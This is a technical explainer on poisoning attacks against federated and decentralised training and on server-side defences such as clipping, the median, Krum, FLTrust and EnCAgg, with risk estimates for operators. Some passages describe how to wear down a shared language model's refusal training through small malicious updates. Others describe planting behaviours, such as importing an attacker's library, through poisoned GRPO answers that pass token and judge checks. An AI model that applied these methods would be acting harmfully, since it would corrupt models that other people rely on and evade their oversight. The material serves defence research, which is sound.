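$$\phi_{\text{bad}} = \phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert}$$

which shrinks every parameter towards zero by the same proportion. If the parameter vector has length 50 and $\mu$ is 2, every parameter shrinks by 4%. All the infected phones started the round from the same shared model, so they push in almost the same direction without exchanging messages.

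The phone sets $\mu$ based on how far the shared model moved in earlier rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the typical deviation from that median, and $\mu$ is the length of the resulting vector. Mouri and colleagues expect the differences between honest clients to be about as large as these movements once training has settled, so a change of this size should not stand out.

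The study tested eight defences with 20% malicious clients. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the model's accuracy was about 95% without an attack. The attack lowered it by about 80 percentage points under four of the defences, but by only 12 to 15 points under the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen by Krum. Two older attacks that relied on more information were slightly more effective against the median. The attack also worked in a simulation of 50,000 clients, with 500 selected per round.

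A ninth defence, FLTrust, limited the loss on MNIST to about seven points by comparing updates with one computed on a small trusted dataset. Mouri and colleagues object that keeping client data on the server violates the principles of federated learning. The objection is weak if the operator can build the dataset from public examples or data from volunteers.

Mouri and colleagues describe their work as the first study of model poisoning without collusion, though *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) had already dealt with backdoor attackers who don't cooperate. Their attack, XFED, damages overall accuracy instead of planting a backdoor, so an operator would probably notice losses as large as those seen on MNIST. XFED also removes only the need for coordination, and the malware still has to infect 20% of the clients.

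### Fine-tuning a language model together

Organisations can use federated learning to fine-tune a shared language model on documents they can't show one another. To save bandwidth, each client can train and send an adapter instead of the whole model. Model replacement works the same way on an adapter, because the server still averages whatever it receives.

The model's safety training may be especially exposed, because the other clients' updates do not reinforce it. Suppose ten law firms fine-tune a chatbot on contracts, and a single score measures how firmly it refuses harmful requests. The contracts contain no such requests, so nine firms' updates leave the score unchanged. The tenth firm trains on examples of obeying harmful requests, and each round it sends an update that would lower the score by 0.2. Averaging the ten updates lowers the score by 0.02 per round, or by 1.0 after 50 rounds,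 without any unusually large update.

If the nine honest firms also trained on examples of refusals, they could outweigh the attacker's update of −0.2 with updates of just +0.03 each. The operator could distribute such examples with the training program, although a malicious client would ignore them.

This example treats refusal as independent of everything else the model learns, which isn't true of a real network. It shows why a few clients could be enough, but not how many a particular attack would need. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments with central training, 90 poisoned examples were enough to implant a backdoor, but clean preference training then suppressed it. A federated operator could try the same preference training on trusted data before release.

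### Sharing answers instead of updates

Some decentralised projects train language models without exchanging updates at all. Independent computers, called nodes, generate answers to questions and share the text, and each node then trains its own model on everyone's answers. Many use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question. A simple program checks each answer, for example by giving 1 if the final number is correct and 0 otherwise. The advantage of answer $i$ is

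$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) demonstrates an attack that works because all tokens in an answer share one advantage. A malicious node submits a correct answer with unwanted text in the reasoning. The checker tests only the format and the final number, so training reinforces the unwanted text along with the correct solution.

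The attack is strongest when half of the answers are poisoned and correct and the other half are wrong. If a fraction $p$ are poisoned and correct and all the rest are wrong, each poisoned answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Multiplying by $p$ gives the total push per answer in the group:

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This peaks at 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, but is still 0.4 when $p$ is 0.2. An attacker who supplies a whole group should therefore fill half of it with gibberish, as Blagoev and colleagues recommend. If every answer in the group is correct, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group.

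The experiments used four nodes, one of them malicious, with models of 1.5 billion parameters. Each training step used 32 questions with 12 answers each, and each experiment ran for 100 steps. The experiments also tested two defences. The token check rejects an answer if any token is not among the 50 that the receiving node's model ranks as most likely at that point. The judge is a separate language model with 14 billion parameters that checks for errors and malicious content.

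| Planted behaviour | Effect on honest nodes' models | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the reasoning with a fixed phrase | Nearly 100% of answers within 40 steps | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Calculate that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Failed | Attack worked until step 50, then faded |
| Import the attacker's software library | Over 50% of programs | Stopped it | Stopped it |
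| Give needlessly long answers | Answers more than twice as long | Failed | Failed |

The library attack has the lowest success rate but may be the most dangerous, because the library can be harmless during training and the attacker can add malicious code to it after people start using the model. Hiding the correct answers from the nodes doesn't prevent these attacks, because a malicious node can generate several solutions and use the most common result.

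The share of malicious nodes matters less when each node chooses its own questions, because the attacker then controls every answer in its groups. In this setting, the false-arithmetic attack lost little strength as the malicious share fell. When all nodes answered the same questions, the fixed-phrase attack failed at very low malicious shares.

The token check requires all nodes to have the same model. It missed the long answers because the model had generated them, and it missed the false arithmetic because "5" was a plausible enough next token. If all nodes also published their random seeds and their hardware gave exactly reproducible results, other nodes could regenerate each answer and reject any that differed.

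The judge works with different models, but it rejected about a quarter of the correct solutions from a standard maths dataset. It accepted under 4% of answers containing the planted phrase when it reasoned before deciding, and 86% when it gave only a verdict. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 37%, apparently because it focused on the mathematics and ignored the irrelevant phrase. None of the attackers tried to manipulate the judge, for example by adding text designed to get an answer approved. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each task to deal with the long answers, but this could also cut off honest solutions to hard problems.

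## Estimating the poisoning risk in a real federated deployment

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, one malicious client planted a backdoor in a single round, but a client can do this only if the server selects it for that round. In Google's Japanese keyboard project, about three quarters of the available phones never took part. A risk estimate therefore starts with how often the server will select a malicious client.

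### The chance of selection

Suppose $N$ clients are eligible, $m$ of them are malicious, and the server draws $n$ at random. The chance that the round includes at least one malicious client is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to fill the round with only honest clients, divided by the total number of ways to fill it. In a large system, $1-(1-m/N)^n$ gives almost the same answer.

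The table applies this to four systems. The third uses the size of Google's keyboard project, but the number of malicious phones is invented.

| System | Malicious clients | Rounds with at least one | One client's share of a round | Average malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clients, 10 drawn | 5 | 41.6% | 10% | 5% |
| 1 million clients, 1,000 drawn | 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 35.5 million phones, 6,500 drawn | 3,550 | 48% | 0.015% | 0.01% |
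| Consortium of 10, all taking part | 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Drawing more clients makes a round more likely to include an attacker, but it also dilutes each attacker's update. If the server accepts updates of any size, an attacker may need to be selected only once to poison the model, so the third column matters most. If the server limits the size of updates, the average share in the last column is a better guide.

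The small chance of selecting a malicious client in each round also adds up over time. In the million-client system, any 30 consecutive rounds have a 95% chance of including a malicious client. This matters most just before a release, because a backdoor inserted then has little time to fade.

The formula assumes that every client is equally likely to be available. Honest phones qualify for training only part of the time, but an attacker can keep its phones plugged in and on wi-fi all day. If a tenth of the honest phones in the million-client system qualify at any moment and all 100 malicious ones do, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious phone rises from 9.5% to about 63%.

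### The case that researchers overstate the risk

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that most published attacks assume far too many malicious clients. To control 25% of the clients of an app with a billion installations, an attacker would need 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or break into other people's, avoid anti-malware software, and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone able to do that could make money more directly by stealing bank logins.

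They proposed upper limits of 0.1% of clients for an attacker who poisons data and 0.01% for one who edits updates. These limits came from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, since there was no record of real attacks to measure. Within them, plain averaging gave the following accuracies:

| Task | No attack | 0.1% poison data | 0.01% edit updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
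| CIFAR-10 photos | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust, but many operators would consider a loss of nine or ten points serious. In their results section, they also report different losses for handwritten characters, about 5 points from poisoned data and 2 from edited updates.

The reported accuracy also makes plain averaging look better than it is, because it is the highest the model reached in any round. A single huge update can stop an unprotected model from learning further, so the highest accuracy may date from before the first attack. An operator who keeps old versions could go back to that model, but one who releases the latest version would release the damaged one.

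Malicious clients also had few chances to attack. The handwriting test drew 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, so with 0.01% of clients malicious, it would include an average of 2.5 malicious updates in total. At the same percentage, Google's 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones would include about 1,950. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that drawing more clients strengthened this attack on plain averaging.

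Their results with a limit on the length of each update are more convincing. The attacks then lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point within the proposed limits, and usually by less than one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. But all these attacks targeted overall accuracy and were not backdoors.

### Backdoors under more realistic conditions

Chen and colleagues, who surveyed the 14 federated platforms, make a similar case about backdoors. They simulated 100 clients, with ten drawn at random each round, and made 1% to 10% of the clients malicious. The clients had different mixes of data, some had slower devices that trained for less time, and some disconnected before sending an update. The server used FedAvg with no defence against poisoning.

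The study tested six backdoor attacks on images, and four of them on text and tabular data as well. Chen and colleagues averaged attack success over the last tenth of training, instead of reporting it for the final round, and measured how much it varied.

In an idealised simulation, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under the more realistic conditions, the results depended heavily on the task:

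- On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, the attack on rare inputs from *Attack of the Tails* worked consistently. Model replacement, Neurotoxin and an attack that splits the trigger among several clients had much lower success rates, whatever the number of malicious clients.
- On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, the split-trigger attack did well at one percentage of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point. An operator would probably notice.
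- On film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates, and the stronger ones did little harm to ordinary accuracy.

Adding malicious clients didn't reliably make an attack stronger. An operator therefore can't apply a success rate from a paper on image classifiers to hospital records, but the results on text are no reason to worry less about a language model.

Model replacement may have performed poorly partly because of the study's rules. Chen and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker would never enlarge its updates, because this visibly harms ordinary accuracy. But model replacement works by enlarging the update, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this without reducing accuracy on the main task. The study doesn't report the scaling used for each attack.

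Chen and colleagues chose an undefended server because that is what most platforms provide. Only three of the 14 platforms in the survey, IBM's framework, Alibaba's FederatedScope and Flower, list robust rules for combining updates. The survey classes Flower and five others as simulators, so only two of the eight platforms for real deployments list such a rule. An operator without one may still have some protection, because 12 of the 14 platforms support differential privacy, which in federated learning usually includes a limit on the length of updates. But the survey covers only what each platform offers, so an operator has to check which features are switched on.

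### Two calculations that make attacks look too hard

Chen and colleagues also use the odds of client selection to argue that many attacks are unrealistic. They calculate that an attacker must compromise 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round of ten. This figure assumes that the server can draw the same client twice in one round. If it can't, the attacker must compromise 69.

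The correction hardly changes the argument, but the requirement for four attackers is questionable. One malicious client can be enough against plain averaging, although some attacks on robust aggregation rules need several in the same round.

The second calculation concerns an attack that lasts five rounds. If the server draws 10% of clients each round, the chance that it selects a particular client in five consecutive rounds is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000, which Chen and colleagues call "almost impossible." But an attacker with five clients needs the server to select at least one of them in each round, and the chance of that is $0.416^5$, or about 1.2%.

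Even the 1.2% figure applies only to five consecutive rounds chosen in advance. The text and table experiments lasted 500 rounds, which raises the chance of at least one such run to about 98%. An attacker who can wait will almost certainly get five rounds in a row, but can't choose when they happen.

The study has two larger gaps. It includes no results for attacks on overall accuracy, because Chen and colleagues left out their incomplete data on these. It also uses only 100 clients, so even at the lowest setting, a single malicious client, the attacker makes up a tenth of every round it joins. This setup is closer to a small consortium than to the phone networks the study is meant to represent.

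The data adds further uncertainty because most standard datasets weren't built for federated learning, so researchers have to divide them among simulated clients. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that the method of division determines how similar the clients' updates are. Real clients may differ in other ways.

### Fake clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the operator already blocks fake accounts. Cao and Gong (2022) challenged this assumption in *MPAF*. An attacker can use free software to run many emulated Android phones on one computer, which avoids the cost of hacking real phones. The fake clients in their study had no training data and had access only to the shared model that the server sent them.

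In a simulation with 1,000 genuine clients, ten fake clients reduced a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing. With 100 fakes, a model trained on shopping records lost 32% accuracy even though the server discarded extreme values. With this defense, it made little difference whether each round included 1% or 100% of the clients. This fits the arithmetic above, because the fakes' average share is the same either way.

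Cao and Gong never tested fewer than 1% fakes, which is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical for edited updates. The two sides mainly disagree about how many clients an attacker can get. To make up a share $s$ of all clients when $N$ are genuine, the attacker needs

$$m = \frac{sN}{1-s}$$

fakes. For a 1% share this is about ten in a system with 1,000 genuine clients and about 359,000 in one the size of Google's keyboard project.

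In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compared the costs of real and fake clients. They assumed that controlling a hacked device costs $1 and that only one in 100 such devices has the target app, so a real client costs $100 and a fake one about $1. They also tried a mix in which the attacker uses data from a few real clients to generate realistic data for the fake ones. In the results below, 20% of the clients are malicious, the server combines updates by taking the median, and random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

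| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 247 fake, 3 real | $300 | 11.7% |
| 200 real | $20,000 | 10.6% |

The mixture did almost as much damage as the hacked devices for 1.5% of the price. The prices are assumptions, but the comparison shows why an operator shouldn't base a risk estimate only on the cost of hacking real phones.

Persistent fake clients can do even more harm. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones and sampled 10% of all clients each round. The fakes made up 16.7% of all clients, though the paper reports 20% because it divides by the number of genuine clients. They pushed the model in the same random direction every round, so their effects added up. The paper tested plain averaging and eight defences on five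 datasets, and the attack raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the model did about as badly as random guessing or worse.

All of this depends on fake clients being able to join the federation. Mouri and colleagues note that client verification can expose them. Mozaffari and colleagues consider large numbers of fake clients unrealistic for Gboard or Apple's Siri, which have strong protections, but plausible for apps built on less secure third-party software or for a model trained across social-media accounts.

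### When one member is a tenth of the system

Random selection of participants gives a consortium no protection if every member takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider tampering with model updates impractical there, because members sign contracts, employ professional security staff and risk prosecution. For consortia, the researchers tested only poisoned data from members' customers, which had no effect even with plain averaging.

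Contracts discourage members from cheating, but they don't stop an intruder or a dishonest employee. Mouri and colleagues also argue that breaching several organisations at once would be extremely difficult, but an attack on plain averaging may require breaching only one. If each of ten members had a 2% chance per year of a breach that reached its training system, the chance of at least one such breach in a year would be 18%. The 2% is an example, and a consortium should replace it with an estimate from its members' security records.

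A member can also raise its influence above 10% by inflating its example count. Under FedAvg, a member that claims nine times as many examples as each of the other nine gets half the total weight.

### Figures to collect

An operator can get most of the figures for its estimate from server logs and configuration files. The best way to measure the cost of adding a client is to have a security team try to register fake ones.

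| Figure | Use in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Clients eligible at each hour, and how many are verified as separate | Gives the real value of $N$ and shows when attackers have the most influence |
| Clients drawn per round and rounds per release | Gives the number of chances to attack |
| Most rounds that one client may join | Limits how often an attacker can reuse a client |
| Largest weight the server gives one client | Shows how much a false example count can achieve |
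| Limit on update length, if any | Determines whether one selection could be enough |
| Cost of adding a client that passes verification | Converts an attacker's budget into a value of $m$ |

Suppose an attacker has $5,000 and the system has a million genuine clients, with 1,000 drawn per round. If a fake client costs $1, the attacker can add 5,000 of them, and over 99% of rounds will include at least one. If verification forces the attacker to buy a $25 phone for each fake client, the attacker can add only 200, and 18% of rounds will include at least one.

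## Choosing how the server combines client updates

Verifying clients reduces the number of attackers in a round, and the combining rule determines how much damage the remaining ones can do. FedAvg sets no limit on this damage, which makes model replacement possible. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that every fixed weighted average has the same weakness. Replacements for FedAvg include clipping, which adds almost no computation, and clustering methods that rely on clients the operator already trusts. Most need the server to see each client's update, which secure aggregation hides.

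### Clipping

Clipping shrinks any update that is longer than a fixed limit $C$:

$$\text{clip}(\Delta_k) = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

The length $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes. Clipping shrinks any update longer than $C$ to length $C$ without changing its direction, and leaves other updates unchanged.

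In the earlier example, nine honest clients each send +0.01 and an attacker sends −5.09, so the average without clipping is −0.5. With a limit of 0.05, the attacker's update is clipped to −0.05 and the average becomes (0.09 − 0.05) / 10 = +0.004. The model still moves in the right direction, but only 40% as far as the +0.01 it would move without the attacker.

But the attacker can send −0.05 in every round. If it targets a parameter that honest clients don't change, as in a backdoor on rare inputs, each round moves that parameter by −0.005. After 100 rounds it has moved by −0.5, as far as the unclipped attack moved it in one round. The server also has to lower the limit as honest updates shrink during training. If they fall to +0.001 while the limit stays at 0.05, the average is −0.0041, and the parameter moves in the opposite direction to the honest updates.

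If the server clips each update to a norm of at most $C$ and weights clients equally, attackers who make up a share $s$ of every round can contribute a total change of at most $sCT$ over $T$ rounds. This limit grows in proportion to $s$, so there is no share of attackers at which clipping suddenly fails. Clipping assumes nothing about the clients' data, but it requires the server to ignore or cap the example counts that clients report.

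### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both combine client updates one parameter at a time. The median takes the middle of the clients' values. The trimmed mean discards an equal number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

Suppose four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and an attacker sends −50. The mean is −9.2 and the median is 1.0. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values, 1.1 and −50, gives 0.97. Clipping each update to a magnitude of 1.1 before averaging gives 0.58, because the attacker's update still counts as −1.1.

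Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate these rules can be. For a class of well-behaved training problems, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of malicious clients, $m$ the number of clients and $n$ the number of examples each one holds. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and the median has an additional term of $1/n$. With 10% attackers and 100 examples per client, the first part is 0.01. A thousand clients reduce the second part to about 0.003, but no number of extra clients reduces the first while the attackers' share stays the same.

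The median and the trimmed mean both need an honest majority of clients. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean also needs an upper estimate of the attackers' share, because the server must trim at least that share of values from each end. The proofs for both rules assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and that extreme gradients are rare.

They also suit small models better than neural networks. Yin and colleagues' guarantee for the median requires at least four times as many clients as parameters, so a model with a million parameters would need over four million clients in every round. Under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a million parameters, that is a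 factor of 1,000, which Baruch and colleagues' attack also exploits.

The median and the trimmed mean both work well against crude attackers. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, two of 40 clients mislabelled their handwritten digits, which cut a simple classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging. Under the same attack, accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

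### Krum

Krum compares whole updates. A simpler rule would pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that two attackers can defeat it. One sends a huge update, which pulls the average of all updates far from the honest ones. The other sends that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance.

Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, each update gets the score

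$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to update $i$. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. In the five-client example with $f = 1$, each score covers the two nearest neighbours. The two clients that sent 1.0 score 0.01, those that sent 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the attacker scores about 5,200. Krum returns 1.0.

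Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, so 20 clients can include at most eight attackers. Honest updates must also agree closely. With 20 clients and four attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. This condition is harder to meet late in training, because the gradient shrinks and the noise in each client's data does not. Krum also needs a lot of computation for large groups, because it compares every pair of updates, and a round of 6,500 phones has 21 million pairs.

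Most operators who want Krum would choose Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates and so discards fewer honest ones. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that standard Multi-Krum is robust, with error bounds never worse than Krum's. A modified version in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) tolerates any number of attackers below half. Bulyan, which runs Krum repeatedly and then trims the selected updates, is guaranteed to be robust only up to $(n-3)/4$ attackers, or five out of 25 clients.

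### Comparison with trusted data

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all treat the majority as honest. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server its own standard of comparison. The operator collects a small clean dataset, about 100 examples in their tests, and in each round the server trains on it to produce an update $\Delta_0$. Each client's update then gets a trust score

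$$t_k = \max\big(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k t_k}\sum_k t_k\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\,\Delta_k$$

If the server's update is (1, 0), a client that sends (0.8, 0.6) gets a weight of 0.8 and an attacker that sends (−50, 0) gets a weight of 0. An honest client that sends (0, 1) also gets a weight of 0, because the trusted data doesn't cover what that client has learned. The rescaling also enlarges very small updates, so a client whose model barely changed can have as much influence as one whose model changed a lot.

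Cao and colleagues proved a bound on the error for any number of attackers, assuming that the clients' data and the trusted data come from the same source. The bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters divided by the number of trusted examples, so it is very loose for a neural network trained with 100 trusted examples. But in experiments, FLTrust resisted mislabelled data, model replacement and two attacks on overall accuracy. On handwritten digits, its error stayed at 4%, the same as FedAvg's error without an attack, even when 60% of clients used an attack designed to defeat FLTrust.

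### Clustering

Clustering methods sort updates into groups and average only a group that looks honest. Older ones split the updates into two and keep the larger group, which throws away honest work when nobody is attacking and fails when attackers are the majority. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, use a few clients known to be honest as reference points. In each round, the server does the following:

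1. It finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and plots every update as a point on that plane.
2. It sets a radius from the distance between two of the trusted clients and joins points that lie close together in dense groups.
3. It keeps the group that matches the trusted clients, along with isolated points that may be honest.
4. It adds artificial points around the edge of the honest group, which can link it to honest outliers, and groups the points again.
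5. It drops the real updates that remain isolated and averages the others at full size.

The method needs at least two trusted clients but no estimate of the number of attackers. The artificial points seem barely worth including, since removing them lowered performance by only about 0.1 points in a news recommendation test. The trusted clients matter much more, because if an attacker controls one of them, the server may use the malicious group as its reference.

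### Honest clients with unusual data

Suppose 100 phones take part in a round and five belong to speakers of a dialect. For a parameter that affects only a dialect word, those five send +0.2 and the others send 0. The plain average is +0.01, so the model slowly learns the word. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean if the server removes five values from each end, so the model never learns the word under either rule. Clipping each value at 0.05 before averaging gives +0.0025, so the model still learns the word, but more slowly. Five attackers planting a backdoor on that word would send the server the same numbers.

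Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this drawback on handwritten digits. They made some digits much rarer than others and gave clients different mixtures. In a separate test, 20% of the clients were attackers that copied one honest client's update every round. That client's data therefore counted several times, and no filter can tell the copies from the original by their content.

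| Rule | Similar data, no attack | Differing data, no attack | Differing data, 20% copying one client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

These models had accuracies of 80% or 90% even though they had learned only the two or three most common digits. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy could miss that a model had stopped working for a minority of users.

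Centred clipping, the best of the protective rules here, starts from a guess $v$ at the average, such as the previous round's result, and clips each client's difference from it:

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}(\Delta_k - v)\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k - v\rVert}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the limit. It limits every client's pull without discarding anyone.

Some of this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose at most two of a server's ten clients are malicious, and the server receives eight 0s and two 1s. If the clients that sent 1 are the attackers, the honest average is 0. If the attackers are two of the clients that sent 0, the honest average is 2/8, or 0.25. The server receives the same values in both cases, so whatever it outputs will be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them.

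Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee an average squared error smaller than a constant times $\delta\rho^2$, where $\delta$ is the malicious share and $\rho^2$ measures how much honest updates differ. Longer training doesn't remove this error. They found an exception for models with enough parameters to fit every client's data, because honest updates to such a model all approach zero at the end of training, and so do the differences between them.

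Bucketing is a remedy for older rules such as the median and Krum. The server averages the updates within random groups of clients, then applies the rule to those averages. Groups of two halve the variance between honest inputs, but they can nearly double the attackers' share, because one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. With five attackers among 25 clients, up to five of 13 groups could be corrupted. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the variance. It proposes averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead, which gave smaller errors in its tests.

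Results from 2026 suggest that the problem is worse outside digit recognition. In *PoCQ*, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) trained a classifier for images of colon tissue on 20 simulated institutions with different mixtures of cases. With no attackers, plain averaging reached 77.6% and Krum 45.5%. In Zhang and colleagues' news-recommendation test, where random guessing scores 50, plain averaging scored 65.2 without an attack, but the median scored 54.1 and Krum 52.9, so both rules lost most of the model's advantage over guessing.

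### Attacks designed for each rule

Suppose seven honest clients send −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which average 0, and four attackers all send 3, which is within the honest range. The plain average of all eleven values is 1.1. The median is 2, and so is the trimmed mean with four values removed from each end. Krum returns 3, because the attackers are one another's nearest neighbours. Clipping each value to between −2 and 2 before averaging gives 0.7, the closest of the five results to the honest average.

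*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* introduced a general method for exploiting this weakness in 2019. The attacker works out the direction the combined update would take without an attack, then searches for malicious updates that push the rule's output as far as possible in the opposite direction. On handwritten digits, this raised the error rate under Krum from 11% to 75%. A defence that measured each update's effect on trusted validation data stopped the version of the attack aimed at the trimmed mean but not the one aimed at Krum.

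Backdoor attackers can exploit Krum too. In a ten-client test in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum chose the malicious update in 34 of 40 rounds. The attack ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, so it would have been easy to notice. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) describes an attack that adjusts a backdoored update until Krum is likely to select it.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 from two studies published in 2026. The first three columns come from Zhang and colleagues, who had 20 clients and used Baruch and colleagues' attack, which makes small, repeated shifts. The last column comes from Shome and Eiers, who made nine of 25 clients malicious and tried six attacks on overall accuracy. The two studies used different models, so figures can be compared only within each study.

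| Rule | No attack | 10% malicious | 60% malicious | 36% malicious, worst to best of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% | 10.0–52.3% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% | 10.0–34.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 16.7% | 10.0–40.5% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% | 10.0–57.4% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% | Not tested |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% | Not tested |
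| DnC | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 51.3–59.9% |
| CRAFT | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 54.1–58.8% |

For each of the three classical rules, at least one attack reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing. FLTrust had withstood an attack designed for it in 2020, but here it lost 24 points of accuracy with only 10% of clients malicious. Withstanding one designer's adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a rule will resist the next attack.

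Newer methods have the best results, but attackers have had less time to target them. DnC removes clients whose updates share a suspicious direction, but it needs an estimate of how many clients are malicious. CRAFT, Shome and Eiers' compression-based method, needs no such estimate, but they designed it for clients with similar data. In some tests where the data differed more, malicious clients gained weight in the combined update.

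Zhang and colleagues also attacked EnCAgg with updates that resembled honest ones in the two plotted directions but differed in the others. Accuracy was still 97.5% with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%. Neither study tested backdoors, so an operator worried mainly about hidden triggers can't rely on these figures.

### Schemes without a server

Some consortia don't want any one member to run the server. In Abed and colleagues' scheme, PoCQ, a small committee of other members checks each update. A committee member compares the length of each layer's changes, and the direction of the whole update, with the medians of the updates it already holds. The member publishes these measurements with its vote so that anyone can recompute them. The scheme expels members who provably cheat and temporarily suspends those whose records are merely unusual.

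Abed and colleagues made four of the 20 institutions malicious and tested five attacks on overall accuracy, again without backdoors. When the institutions had different data, PoCQ rejected 93% of updates with added random noise and 91% of updates with reversed signs. It rejected only 5% of Min-Max updates and none from Baruch and colleagues' attack, whose updates were closer to the group's direction than honest ones were (average cosine similarity of 0.69 against 0.23). But PoCQ suspended only four of 80 honest members over the five runs, while two older schemes excluded 25 and 42.

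Missing the subtle attacks did little harm in this test, because Baruch and colleagues' attack barely affected even plain averaging, which scored 77.0%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the same attack with half the share of attackers lowered plain averaging's score from 82% to 37%. One likely reason is that their clients sent 5,000 updates each instead of 50, so small shifts could accumulate over 100 times as many updates. Raj P V and colleagues complain more generally that studies use such different datasets, data splits and attack settings that their defences are hard to compare. An operator testing a rule should at least run it for the same number of rounds as its own system.

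### When clipping is enough

The limit on total change, $sCT$, gives a rough way to decide. In a system the size of Google's earlier keyboard project, with 0.01% of phones malicious and 3,000 rounds, the attackers can contribute at most 0.3 times the clipping limit over all of training. The attacker in the larger Neurotoxin test sent 150 updates in rounds of 100 clients, which could contribute up to 1.5 times the limit, five times as much, and this was enough for a lasting backdoor.

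Clipping alone is a reasonable choice in such a system, especially since it kept overall accuracy losses to one percentage point in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests. But the margin is thin, because if malicious phones are always available and honest ones only a tenth of the time, the attackers' total rises to about 3 times the limit, twice the Neurotoxin figure. For a large phone network, spending money on verifying clients will probably improve safety more than using a more complicated rule, which would also drop rare words and dialects.

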